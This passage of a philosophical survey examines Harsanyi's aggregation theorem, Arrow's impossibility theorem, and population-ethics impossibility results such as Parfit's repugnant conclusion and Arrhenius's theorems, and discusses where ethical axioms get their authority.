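She suggests that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory arrived in the 1940s. People could say which of two lives was better for the person living it, but the meaning of the word did not determine exactly how much better. If so, Harsanyi was free to stipulate that differences in well-being are differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, just as a physics textbook can stipulate that "mass" means rest mass. She calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup" because the stipulation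 would make the word more precise without contradicting what people already meant by it.

Her reply depends on the premise that the word was indeterminate and that Harsanyi's scale was one of its acceptable meanings. No theorem could establish this premise, because it is a philosophical claim about language. She supports it by examining other possible scales. One alternative is to count the smallest noticeable steps between levels of pleasure, but two states that we consider nearly equal in value might be many such steps apart. A scale based on gambles at least reflects how much is at stake in a change. She admits that her discussion is sketchy and somewhat inconclusive.

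Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list further alternatives. One is to compare changes directly, by asking whether swapping a coconut for an apple is as good for Ella as swapping an apple for a banana. If she can answer such questions without thinking about gambles, we have a second scale, which may differ from the first.

Even if Greaves is right about the word "well-being", Harsanyi's gain is limited. Suppose two people agree about every choice between prospects. One measures well-being by von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and says she maximizes the total. The other squares those numbers, calls the results well-being, and says he gives priority to the worse off. If both scales are acceptable meanings of the word, neither person is mistaken. The theorem supports the choices they both make, but not calling those choices utilitarian rather than prioritarian.

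### Starting with a utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin take the opposite approach to Greaves. They assume that well-being has an independent scale, as Sen wanted, and imagine an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by total well-being on that scale. They also assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles while satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory and the Pareto principle. They prove that the independent well-being numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

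A numerical example illustrates the proof. The utilitarian observer ranks three outcomes as equally good: Ella has 10 units of well-being and Finn has none, Finn has 10 and Ella has none, or each has 5. If the ranking can be extended as Fleurbaey and Mongin assume, then by Harsanyi's theorem some weighted sum of utilities must also rank these outcomes as equal. Now suppose utility is the square root of well-being. The first two outcomes get the same score only if the weights are equal. With weights of 1, they score 3.16 each, but the third scores 4.47. No weights make all three scores equal, so utility cannot be the square root of well-being. In general, Fleurbaey and Mongin show that the weighted sum of utilities can match the utilitarian ranking on enough outcomes only if each person's utility is a linear function of their well-being.

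Fleurbaey and Mongin then apply Harsanyi's theorem again, to observers who did not start out as utilitarians. Any observer who satisfies the theorem's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the independent well-being numbers. The weights can still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

Their key premise, that the utilitarian ranking can be extended to gambles, has philosophical content even though it is stated formally. Suppose Ella and Finn can either have 4 units of well-being each for certain or take a single coin toss that gives them 10 each or nothing. If their utility is the square root of their well-being, both prefer the 4 units, because the toss has an expected utility of only 1.58, compared with 2. But the toss has the higher expected total of well-being, 10 rather than 8. A utilitarian who cares about expected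 totals would choose it against the wishes of both, which violates the Pareto principle. The premise excludes this case, so it does not allow people to be cautious about well-being itself.

Fleurbaey and Mongin say that Harsanyi would be inconsistent to reject the premise, and that they cannot see any other utilitarian theorist rejecting it as irrelevant to utilitarian ethics. They may be right, but a prioritarian has no reason to accept the premise. They do not claim otherwise, since they present the theorem as an answer to Sen and not as a proof of utilitarianism.

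Greaves instead objects that if "well-being" has no exact meaning independent of gambles, the extra numbers in such theorems are "just so much uninterpreted mathematics". Her defence of Harsanyi is incompatible with Fleurbaey and Mongin's, because hers requires that well-being have no determinate scale of its own and theirs requires that it have one.

### Measuring utility like length

The philosopher John Broome has argued that expected utility theory itself contains both a ranking of prospects and an operation for mixing them, such as tossing a coin between two. This makes utility look more like length, which we can measure on a meaningful scale because we can put two rods end to end as well as see which one is longer.

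In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that he and Sen had ignored this feature of the theory. But he argues that it gives no normatively compelling reason to prefer von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to other numbers, because the original objection also applies to the fuller theory.

In the square root example, the value of a coin toss on the utility scale is the average of the two prizes' values. On the well-being scale, where the numbers are the squares of the utilities, the rule is more complicated. We take the square roots of the prizes' values, average them, and square the result, so an even chance of 1 or 9 has a value of 4. Both scales describe the same preferences and the same mixtures. The utility scale has simpler arithmetic, but Broome's argument needs the further premise, which is philosophical rather than technical, that the scale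 with the simplest arithmetic is the one that matters morally.

Broome's other proposal uses comparisons of how strongly people prefer one thing to another. Weymark shows that these comparisons add something to expected utility theory, whose axioms concern only which prospects people prefer. The proposal needs the philosophical premise that people have such strengths of preference and that these strengths are relevant to welfare. It also needs a formal axiom that makes them agree with people's preferences over gambles. Mongin had developed an earlier argument of this kind himself. Fleurbaey and Mongin call that argument question-begging, because its connecting axiom assumes almost exactly what Sen had asked Harsanyi to prove.

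### An ethics concerned only with people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Harsanyi's work a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century. They like the Pareto principle because it makes moral evaluation depend only on how things go for individuals, not on the separate interests of a state or a culture. On their account, someone whose ethics concerns only how people fare and who accepts expected utility theory has to add up people's utilities.

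They agree with Sen that this is not yet utilitarianism. The missing premise is what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it has greater expected well-being. If this is true, utility is a linear function of well-being, and the sum of utilities ranks outcomes the same way as total well-being. The hypothesis is philosophical, and Broome himself finds it implausible at first sight. It implies that someone with a moderately good life has no reason to turn down an even chance of doubling their well-being or losing all of it.

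Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given Harsanyi's conditions and the principle of impartiality, everyone must have essentially the same utility function, so a single attitude to risks in well-being is correct for everyone. They don't find this credible, but if we have to pick one attitude for everybody, neutrality seems privileged because it treats possible gains and losses symmetrically.

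This defence is weak. If it is incredible that everyone should have the same attitude to risk, we have reason to doubt one of the premises that imply it. Symmetry is also a poor guide to how someone should gamble with their own life, since most people would fear losing everything more than they would want to double what they have.

Dietrich (2025) describes utility as a mixture of a person's welfare and their attitude to risks in welfare, and proposes a measure that separates the two. On this measure, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism. Dietrich also argues that Harsanyi implicitly made society neutral to risks in welfare, which overrules people's own attitudes. He proposes that society should adopt their average attitude instead.

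### One dose and two patients

The objections so far have been about what follows from Harsanyi's conditions if we accept them. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the conditions themselves, arguing that society's ranking need not satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

Suppose Gita and Hugo have the same fatal illness, equal claims to treatment and equally good lives ahead of them. There is one dose of medicine, and it cannot be divided. We could give it to Gita or toss a coin for it. We can add a third option, in which a coin toss determines whether both get a dose or neither does. If we count each survival as 1, Harsanyi's formula with equal weights gives all three options the same score.

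| Option | Gita's chance of survival | Hugo's chance of survival | Expected number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Gita | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Toss a coin for the dose | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Toss a coin for two doses or none | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The first two options tie because of the independence axiom. It implies that if saving Gita is as good as saving Hugo, a coin toss between these outcomes is as good as either one. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Hugo a fair chance. He was willing to accept the axiom for individuals, who may reasonably care only about where they end up, but he thought society should also care about how it makes its choices.

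In a 1975 article on whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", Harsanyi answered that people who decide on behalf of others should meet at least as high a standard of rationality as they do in their private affairs. He also argued that a lottery has no moral value in itself, because accidents of birth already distribute advantages by a kind of lottery.

Neither point is a good answer to Diamond. The first assumes that the axiom is part of the standard for social choices, which he denied. As for the second, if a doctor gives Gita the dose because she is his cousin, Hugo can object to being denied a chance, even if an accident of birth made her, and not him, the cousin. Harsanyi could say that the lottery is useful only because it prevents favouritism. But many people would still want the doctor to toss a coin if he had no favourite.

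A better defence of the axiom is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Hugo dies after losing a fair toss" is not the same outcome as "Hugo dies without having had a chance", so the axiom no longer implies that the toss is only as good as giving Gita the dose. We can then accept Diamond's judgement about the case, but the theorem is weaker, because the axiom rules out very little if we can always add to the description of an outcome. The axiom also becomes hard to apply, because the theory requires us to rank every prospect we can construct from the outcomes, including one in which Hugo is certain to lose a fair toss.

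The last two options tie under the Pareto principle because Gita and Hugo have the same chances in both. But in the second option, with one dose, one of them will certainly live and the other die, while in the third, with two doses or none, they will both live or both die. Someone who values equality for its own sake could therefore prefer the third option. Greaves acknowledges that such a person has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for prospects. The proof of the aggregation theorem depends on the same kind of comparison, between the two coin tosses for Ella's and Finn's fruit, so anyone who objects to the tie is also rejecting the step that led to a sum.

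### When people disagree about the odds

In all these examples, everyone knows the probabilities. In Savage's version of expected utility theory, people judge the probabilities for themselves. Economists regard this version as standard, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) report that neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well to it. In their view, this challenges any use of the theorems, not only their use in defending utilitarianism.

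Suppose Ella is 80 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow, while Finn is 80 per cent sure that it will stay dry. They consider a bet that would raise the winner's utility by 10 and lower the loser's by 10. Each expects to gain 6, so by the Pareto principle the bet is better than no bet. But if an observer gives them equal weight and applies a single probability of rain to both, one's expected gain always cancels the other's expected loss. The observer must then consider the bet no better than no bet, contrary to the Pareto principle.

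The natural response is that Ella and Finn's agreement should not count, since they want the bet for incompatible reasons. Greaves mentions an argument along these lines by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, that people have authority over their own tastes but their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. We could therefore apply the Pareto principle only when people agree about the probabilities. But this gives up the simple idea that made the principle seem almost trivial, that society should not block something everyone wants.

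## What follows when plausible axioms conflict

We can resolve the conflict over Ella and Finn's bet by restricting the Pareto principle or by judging each person's prospects by that person's own probabilities. Both options are consistent, so the conflict alone gives us no reason to prefer one over the other.

An impossibility theorem states a fact about functions, not about what anyone ought to do. For example, a proof that no rule satisfies four axioms shows that every rule violates at least one of them. This has a moral consequence only for people who hold each axiom as a strict requirement. Assuming that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, at least one of their requirements must be mistaken. That normative conclusion depends on normative premises, and it doesn't identify which requirement is mistaken.

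For people who treat axioms only as good features for a rule to have, an impossibility theorem shows that every rule lacks at least one of those features. They are like someone who wants a flat that is cheap, large and central when no such flat exists. She has not made a mistake, but she has to decide which of the three matters most to her.

In both cases we still have to decide what to give up, and that depends on the reasons for each axiom. Those reasons often depend on what we want the rule to do, as the arguments over Arrow's theorem show.

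### A majority against every option

Three trustees have to decide whether to build a small, medium or large library. Ivy wants to spend as little as possible. Jack wants a medium library but would rather build too much than too little. Kim wants a large one, and thinks a medium one would cost a lot without being big enough to be useful.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | Small | Medium | Large |
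| Jack | Medium | Large | Small |
| Kim | Large | Small | Medium |

Ivy and Kim prefer small to medium, Ivy and Jack prefer medium to large, and Jack and Kim prefer large to small. Whichever option the trustees choose, two of the three prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785.

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the trustees vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins. A chair who wants a large library can put small against medium first. Small wins and then loses to large.

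### Arrow's theorem

We could avoid cycles by giving up majority voting, but Arrow proved that every way of turning individual rankings into a collective one has a similar problem. He assumed at least three options and a finite number of voters. The now-standard version of his theorem uses the following conditions.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every combination of individual rankings.
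- Ordering: the answer is a ranking of all the options, possibly with ties, and it is transitive.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Nondictatorship: there is nobody whose preference between any two options always prevails, whatever the others want.

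No rule satisfies all five. We can prove this for the trustees by assuming the first four conditions and finding a dictator.

We first show that if some of the trustees can win on one pair of options against the opposition of everyone else, they can win on every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts small above medium whenever Jack and Kim prefer small and Ivy doesn't. Let Jack and Kim rank small over medium over large, while Ivy puts medium first and ranks the other two however she likes. The collective ranking puts small above medium, by assumption, and medium above large, by the Pareto condition, so it puts small above large. By independence, this result can depend only on preferences between small and large, and Ivy's could be anything. Jack and Kim therefore decide between small and large, and similar arguments cover the other pairs.

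Next, let Ivy rank small over medium over large, while Jack and Kim rank medium over large over small. All three prefer medium to large, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts small above large, Ivy has won on that pair against both of the others, which makes her a dictator. If it doesn't, medium must be above small, so Jack and Kim have won on that pair against Ivy and can decide every pair together.

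In that case, we return to the preferences in the table. Jack and Kim both prefer large to small, so the collective ranking puts large above small. If it also puts medium above small, Jack is a dictator, because only he prefers medium to small. If it doesn't, it must put large above medium. Only Kim prefers large to medium, so Kim is a dictator. With more voters, we can keep dividing the winning group in the same way until one person is left.

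The conflict needs all five conditions, because if we give up any one of them, some rule satisfies the rest.

| Condition given up | A rule that satisfies the others |
|---|---|
| Nondictatorship | Adopt Ivy's ranking |
| Pareto | Always rank the options alphabetically |
| Independence | Rank options by their Borda scores |
| Ordering | Compare each pair by majority vote |
| Unrestricted domain | Majority vote, with an odd number of voters whose preferences all fit a single scale |

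The last row refers to a result by the economist Duncan Black. If each voter has a favourite point on a scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction, majority voting with an odd number of voters produces no cycles. Kim's preferences don't fit this pattern because she ranks the middle option last. If she ranked large over medium over small, medium would beat the other two.

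Few people would recommend the first two rules, but the other three all have defenders. The theorem treats the five rows alike.

### Whether elections reveal a popular will

The American political scientist William Riker drew a much larger conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He distinguished two views of democracy. On the view he called populist, voting reveals what the people want, and the government ought to do it. On the view he called liberal, elections only need to let voters remove officials from time to time.

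Riker thought social choice theory had discredited populism. Different reasonable rules can choose different winners from the same preferences, as the Borda count and majority comparisons do in the five-voter election. Cycles let leaders get the result they want by controlling the agenda, and voters may misreport their preferences. We can't tell from the result alone whether any of this has happened. Riker concluded that election results have no meaning as expressions of a popular will.

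Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule can handle every combination of preferences in the way he required. The preferences in a particular election may cause no trouble. If Jack and Kim agreed with Ivy, nobody would doubt what the trustees wanted. Riker therefore needs the further claim that troublesome cases are common, or at least that we can't recognize them.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie disputed this in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He re-examined the published examples of cycles and manipulation, including Riker's claim that manipulation of the issues led to the American Civil War, and argued that almost all of them rested on factual errors. He concluded that cycles are neither frequent nor harmful enough to undermine democracy. This is the right kind of reply to Riker, because Arrow's theorem doesn't establish how often cycles occur or how much harm they do. But the reply depends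 on historical evidence about what legislators wanted, which is hard to recover, and Arrow's conditions still conflict.

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied differently in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986). They pointed out that a populist can treat votes as evidence about a question whose correct answer does not depend on the vote. For example, if three people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about whether a bridge is safe, and their errors are independent, the majority has a 64.8 per cent chance of being right. On this view, a voting rule needs to be reliable, and violating one of Arrow's conditions matters only if it makes the rule less reliable. The reply works best for questions like the safety of a bridge and is less convincing for the library, where the trustees may know all the facts and simply want different things.

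They also argued that Riker's liberalism is open to his own objection. If election results are arbitrary, so is the removal of an official, and the threat of removal gives officials no reason to govern well. Riker could answer that a vote on whether to keep one official has only two options, so it can't produce a cycle. But most elections put the incumbent against several challengers, and whether the incumbent survives can depend on who else is running.

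These writers disagree about what elections are for. If elections are meant to find out what the people as a whole want, a cycle is a serious failure, because there is no answer. If they are meant to discover which policy is correct, a cycle provides only weak evidence about that. If they are meant to keep officials accountable, a cycle matters only to the extent that it protects bad officials.

### What independence leaves out

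The economist Marc Fleurbaey has a different purpose, which is to evaluate how well a society distributes resources. He argues that Arrow's independence condition excludes information we should use for that purpose.

Suppose Ivy and Jack are to share 12 apples and 12 pears, and one of them will get all the apples and the other all the pears. Ivy considers a pear as good as two apples, while Jack considers it as good as four. Who should get the apples?

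The 12 apples are as good for Ivy as a third of everything, since 4 apples and 4 pears are worth 12 apples to her. For Jack they are only as good as a fifth of everything. If we want to make the worse share as large as possible in this sense, we should give the apples to Ivy. If they swapped tastes, we should give them to Jack.

Independence doesn't allow this. It lets us use only the facts that Ivy prefers the division in which she gets the pears and Jack prefers the one in which he does. Both facts still hold after they exchange tastes, so the ranking must stay the same. Fleurbaey would weaken the condition so that the ranking could also depend on which other bundles each person finds exactly as good as the one they receive. We could learn this from people's choices, without comparing Ivy's utility with Jack's. The measure in the example comes from the economists Elisha Pazner and David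 Schmeidler. Fleurbaey and François Maniquet developed a theory from measures of this kind in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011).

This is a good argument against independence in the evaluation of resources. Independence would require us to ignore something relevant to fairness, and Arrow's theorem gives us no reason to ignore it. But relaxing the condition doesn't determine what to put in its place. If we measured bundles in apples alone instead of shares of everything, whoever received the apples would have 12 and the other would have more, so the worse share would be the same in both divisions. The theorist again needs a moral argument to defend one measure over another.

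The case for independence is stronger in elections. The Borda count violates it. In the five-voter election, B won by seven points to six, but if the two voters who ranked B over C over A had moved C to last place, A would have won by eight points to seven, even though nobody had changed how they ranked A against B. Those two voters can therefore help B by exaggerating how much they like C. An economist who estimates people's tastes from what they buy may have less reason to worry about such exaggeration. Candidates also don't come in quantities, as apples and pears do. We can ask Ivy how many pears she would exchange for 12 apples, but there is no similar question about a senator. Someone could consistently reject Arrow's independence condition for evaluating a tax reform and accept it for choosing a president.

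### From a million good lives to a billion poor ones

More information about people's preferences helped Fleurbaey escape Arrow's theorem, and full welfare comparisons would help too. But Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, points out that another impossibility, about populations of different sizes, remains even if we know everything about people's welfare and can compare it exactly.

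Suppose a million people each have a welfare of 100, where zero is the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. We add another million people at 20. Their lives are worth living, and nobody else is affected, so it's hard to see how adding them could make things worse. Then we raise the newcomers' welfare and lower the original people's until everyone is at 65. This seems to be an improvement, because welfare is now equal and the average has risen from 60 to 65.

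We can repeat both steps. Each time, we double the population by adding people at a fifth of the current welfare level, and then bring everyone to 65 per cent of that level.

| Rounds | Number of people | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
| 1 | 2 million | 65 | 130 million |
| 2 | 4 million | 42.25 | 169 million |
| 5 | 32 million | 11.6 | 371 million |
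| 10 | 1,024 million | 1.35 | 1,379 million |

After ten rounds, more than a billion people have lives barely worth living. After twenty, there are more than a trillion people, each with a welfare of about 0.02. If no step made things worse and "at least as good as" is transitive, the final population is at least as good as the first, and since the equalizing steps were improvements, it is better.

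In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "the repugnant conclusion" to the claim that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) adapts Parfit's picture of such a life, which consists of working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

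Total utilitarians reach the conclusion immediately, because total wellbeing is larger. The argument by steps is more troubling because it doesn't rely on totals, only on the addition step, the equalizing step and transitivity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject at least one of these.

### Giving up a premise

Many theorists reject the addition step. One way to do this is to set a critical level of welfare above zero and count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above that level. A population's value is then the sum of each person's welfare minus the critical level. With a critical level of 25, the original million people have a value of 75 million, and adding a million at 20 reduces it to 70 million. Equalizing at 65 raises it to 80 million, so the first full round is still an improvement. The second round reduces it to 69 million, so the sequence stops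 being an improvement long before it reaches the repugnant conclusion.

But a critical level also leads to what Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that adding bad lives can be better than adding good ones. Adding a thousand people in agony, at −100 each, reduces the value by 125,000, while adding 26,000 people at 20 reduces it by 130,000. On this theory, adding the thousand people in agony is therefore better than adding the 26,000 people whose lives are worth living.

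Another approach gives each additional person less weight as the population grows. Yew-Kwang Ng's version multiplies average welfare by a number that increases with population size but never exceeds a fixed limit. Arrhenius applies it to a population of one person with a welfare of 100. He assumes that each additional person adds 90 per cent as much to the multiplier as the previous one. Adding two people at 1 then gives a total value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so on this view it is again better to add the bad life.

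*Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2022) shows that any theory in a broad class implies the sadistic conclusion if it avoids the repugnant one. These theories value a population of equally well-off people by taking the difference between their welfare and some reference level, and multiplying it by a positive number that never falls as the population grows. The class includes total and average utilitarianism, critical-level theories and Ng's theory. The result also assumes, roughly, that existing inequalities matter less and less as we add more people at a single level of welfare.

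We could reject the equalizing step instead. Theodore Sider devised a formula that gives full weight to the person with the highest positive welfare and progressively less to each person below. If the second person counts for 90 per cent, two people at 50 each have a value of 95. Moving them to 59 and 40.5 raises the value to 95.45, although total welfare falls and the two people started out equal. Sider did not accept the formula, because of its implications for distribution.

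Rendall rejects the addition step for a subtler reason. He argues that adding the worse-off people makes the outcome worse because the resulting inequality makes it better to move on to the equal population, which is worse than the original one. His argument does not assume that inequality is bad in itself. On his view, adding a million people at 20 in our example is bad because we would then have reason to bring everyone to 65. This explanation is less convincing if nobody could carry out the equalizing step, for instance because the two groups live on different planets.

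### Arrhenius's theorem

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, so the argument by steps is not a problem for them. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem is meant to challenge them as well. It replaces the ban on the repugnant conclusion with a weaker condition, and the other premises with ones he considers harder to deny. Here are the conditions in plain words, with some technical detail left out.

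- Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Limited priority: a slight gain for one person does not outweigh large losses for any number of others. For some number of people, keeping their lives excellent instead of barely good matters at least as much.
- Non-elitism: a slight loss for one of the better off can be outweighed by gains to enough people who are worse off.
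- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding them is no better than adding any number of good lives.
- Weak quality: whatever population we start with, there are numbers of excellent and terrible lives such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius proves that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five axioms. The proof takes many pages because Arrhenius has to choose the right population sizes, but it ends with a cycle of five populations. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are the lowest levels at which a life is worth living.

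1. Start with some excellent lives and some terrible ones.
2. This is at least as good as a population in which all the terrible lives have risen to level 3 and some of the excellent ones have fallen to it, by repeated use of limited priority.
3. That is at least as good as a vast population entirely at level 3, by weak quality and limited priority.
4. That is better than a population of the same size at levels 1 and 2, by dominance.
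5. That is at least as good as one containing all the original excellent lives and a vast number at level 1, by repeated use of non-elitism.

Weak non-sadism implies that the fifth population is at least as good as the first, which has terrible lives instead of the lives at level 1. The first population would then be better than itself.

Anyone who accepts the repugnant conclusion because they accept total utilitarianism must reject weak quality. A total utilitarian prefers a population with a million people at welfare −100 and 201 million at welfare 1 to a population of a million people at welfare 100, because total welfare is 101 million in the first and 100 million in the second. Arrhenius calls this type of result the very repugnant conclusion. He notes that someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject this one by giving more weight to suffering than to happiness. Such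 a person would have to give up one of the other four conditions.

One can also resist weak non-sadism. Anyone who rejects the addition step thinks that adding enough barely good lives to an excellent population can make it much worse. Perhaps adding a thousand terrible lives to a trillion excellent ones does less damage than that. This position is consistent, but it makes the drawback of rejecting the addition step clearer.

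Another suggestion is that some populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Arrhenius acknowledged that his 2000 theorem assumes that any two populations are comparable, but the 2011 theorem drops this assumption. Someone who thinks a population of excellent lives and a vast population of poor ones are incomparable must therefore say which of the five conditions is false, since several of them require one population to be at least as good as another.

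### Giving up transitivity

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that "better than" is not transitive. If so, we could keep all our judgements about particular pairs, agreeing that every step in the table is an improvement while denying that the billion people at 1.35 are better off as a population than the original million.

Some philosophers, including John Broome, think "better than" is transitive as a matter of meaning. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, just as with "taller than". Arrhenius is inclined to agree, but he also has a reply that doesn't depend on this view. He says we can restate his theorems as claims about what people ought to choose, without mentioning transitivity. The theorems then imply that in some situations every available choice is wrong.

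In Arrow's case, we can accept a cycle. If the trustees' preferences form one, they can draw lots for the library, and nobody has to believe that the winning option is the best. A cycle in our judgements of what is better is harder to accept. Someone who had to choose one of the eleven populations from round 0 to round 10 could find that each was worse than some other. She would need a further principle to choose, and it would probably conflict with one of the judgements she gave up transitivity to keep.

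### A statement by 29 researchers

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers, most of them philosophers and economists, agree that a theory of population ethics need not avoid the repugnant conclusion to be minimally adequate. They also agree that the conflict between the conclusion and other plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive.

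The signatories deny that a theory is required to avoid the repugnant conclusion, but they leave open whether avoiding it is a good feature. They do not say that the conclusion is true. This is why Susumu Cato could sign the statement and, a year later, publish the theorem with Bossert and Kamaga about theories that avoid the conclusion. Bossert and colleagues describe avoidance as a condition that many scholars in the field endorse, though not all accept it.

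The signatories give different reasons, and some reject the reasons others give. Several concern whether our reactions are reliable. We can't easily imagine a trillion people, or grasp how a large number of small amounts of value adds up. We may picture ourselves in both populations and prefer the one in which we would live better. We may also imagine lives barely worth living as worse than the definition allows.

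These are fair reasons for suspicion, but they also apply to other premises. Weak non-sadism covers "any number" of good lives, and non-elitism may require enormous numbers of people to gain before their gains outweigh one person's loss. If we can't trust our intuitions about vast populations, we should be less confident in those conditions too, so the theorem provides weaker support for the repugnant conclusion.

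Another argument is that theories usually thought to avoid the conclusion still share some of what makes it repugnant. Average utilitarianism is an example. Suppose a billion people have already lived, with a welfare of 0.5 each. Adding a million people at 100 would raise the average to 0.60, while adding nine billion people at 1 would raise it to 0.95. The average principle therefore favours adding the nine billion poor lives. It does so only because the earlier people were so badly off, but many people would still find this repugnant.

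Some signatories give a practical reason. The repugnant conclusion requires populations of unlimited size, and theories that disagree about those may agree about every choice we will actually face. If so, how a theory handles realistic cases may matter more than whether it implies the conclusion. Others doubt that we can define a life worth living without relying on a theory of population ethics. If we can't, we can't use the conclusion to test such theories.

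Some readers objected that collecting signatures is a poor way to settle a philosophical question, and that the statement offers little new argument. The agreement of 29 experts is some evidence that a reasonable theory can imply the conclusion, but the signatories did not survey the field, so we can't tell how many of their colleagues would have refused to sign. The statement also leaves much of the difficulty unresolved. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem uses the weaker condition, so it still applies even if theories don't have to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

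Zuber and colleagues end with a remark by Parfit, who late in his career described part of his earlier reasoning as a mistake: "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible." The remark is true if the premises have independent support stronger than our objection to the conclusion. But we have reason to accept a premise such as the addition step largely because it seems plausible, so it would be odd to ignore how implausible its consequences seem.

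### Must philosophers change their positions?

Plott claims that when our postulates prove inconsistent, we must alter our philosophical positions "accordingly". Endriss and Schmidtlein contrast this claim with Mongin's warning against reading too much into technical results.

Plott is right about anyone who held all the axioms as strict requirements. For example, someone who accepts transitivity and is 90 per cent confident in each of Arrhenius's five conditions has to become less confident in some of them, because her doubts total only 50 percentage points and need to total at least 100.

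His claim is too strong to hold in general. A total utilitarian already rejects weak quality, so Arrhenius's theorem gives her no reason to change her position. Arrow's theorem also does not refute someone who never thought elections reveal a popular will. People who regard the axioms as desirable features can continue to value all of them while accepting that some will have to give way, as a liberal can still value both personal liberty and the Pareto principle after Sen's paradox. They may have to change their plans, for example by no longer looking for a voting rule without defects, but they need not change their values.

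Even for people who do have to change, "accordingly" suggests more guidance than a theorem provides. Arrhenius goes further than his proof allows when he says we seem forced to conclude that no moral theory can be justified. If our considered beliefs are inconsistent, no theory can agree with all of them, but a theory that contradicts one of them could still be justified if we had good reason to give that belief up.

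Logic doesn't determine which belief to give up. Five people could each reject a different one of Arrhenius's conditions and all be consistent. To choose between them, we would have to ask why anyone believed each condition, whether that reason still holds for populations of trillions, and how bad it would be to act on the theory that remains. The person who rejects weak quality, for example, has to explain to the million people at −100 why 201 million lives barely worth living make their suffering acceptable.

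## Where axioms could get their authority

A proof can transfer support from axioms to a conclusion, or doubt from the conclusion back to the axioms, but the support or doubt has to come from somewhere else. We could defend an axiom by deriving it from more basic axioms, but then someone could ask why we should accept those. At some point we need a reason that is not another derivation.

### Sidgwick's abstract axioms

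One answer is that some axioms need no further reason because we can see that they are true by reflecting carefully. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended this answer in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He began with ordinary moral rules, such as the rule that people should keep their promises. Almost everyone accepts this rule until we ask whether a promise still binds someone if the other party lied to obtain it, or has since died. The rule is too vague to serve as an axiom, and people stop agreeing about it once we make it precise.

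Sidgwick set four tests for a self-evident principle. Its terms must be clear and precise, it must still seem evident after careful reflection, it must be consistent with the other principles we accept as self-evident, and people as competent as we are must not deny it. He thought few ordinary rules passed, but some much more abstract principles did.

- Justice: if it is right for one person to treat another in some way, it is right for anyone else in a relevantly similar position.
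- Prudence: a good or bad experience doesn't matter less merely because it comes later.
- Benevolence: one person's good is no more important, from an impartial point of view, than anyone else's.

The best argument for this approach is that it is hard to find anything more certain to argue from. Suppose someone says that a year of pain at 70 matters less to her than a year of pain at 40. She might have a reason, such as the chance that she won't live to 70. But if she says her only reason is the date, we can see that something is wrong with her reasoning without needing a further premise.

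These principles are easy to accept partly because they settle so little. Sidgwick admitted that they are too abstract to determine directly what we should do in a particular case. The principle of benevolence, for example, doesn't specify what is good for a person. It doesn't clearly require us to add up people's good either, since someone who gives priority to the worst off can also claim to treat everyone's good as equally important.

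A more serious difficulty is that principles can each seem evident and still be inconsistent with each other. Sidgwick, for example, thought it rational to promote everyone's happiness, but he could find no argument against a person who takes her own happiness as her ultimate aim. The two aims conflict whenever helping others requires a real sacrifice. He could reconcile them only by supposing that the universe rewards people who do their duty, and he did not claim to have proved that.

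Even in mathematics, an axiom that seems obvious can be false. In the 1890s the German logician Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that implied, roughly, that every condition determines a set. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that this leads to a contradiction. The set of all sets that don't contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it didn't.

Despite such cases, the fact that an axiom seems evident may still be some reason to believe it. If two usually reliable witnesses contradict each other, one of them is wrong, but we don't conclude that witnesses are worthless. We do need something other than their apparent reliability to decide which one to believe. Similarly, the axioms of the impossibility theorems often seem about equally compelling, so we need some other reason to decide which to reject.

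### Paying three pounds for nothing

Another answer is that some axioms are requirements of rationality, so anyone who violates them does badly by their own standards. The usual example is the money-pump argument for transitivity, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955.

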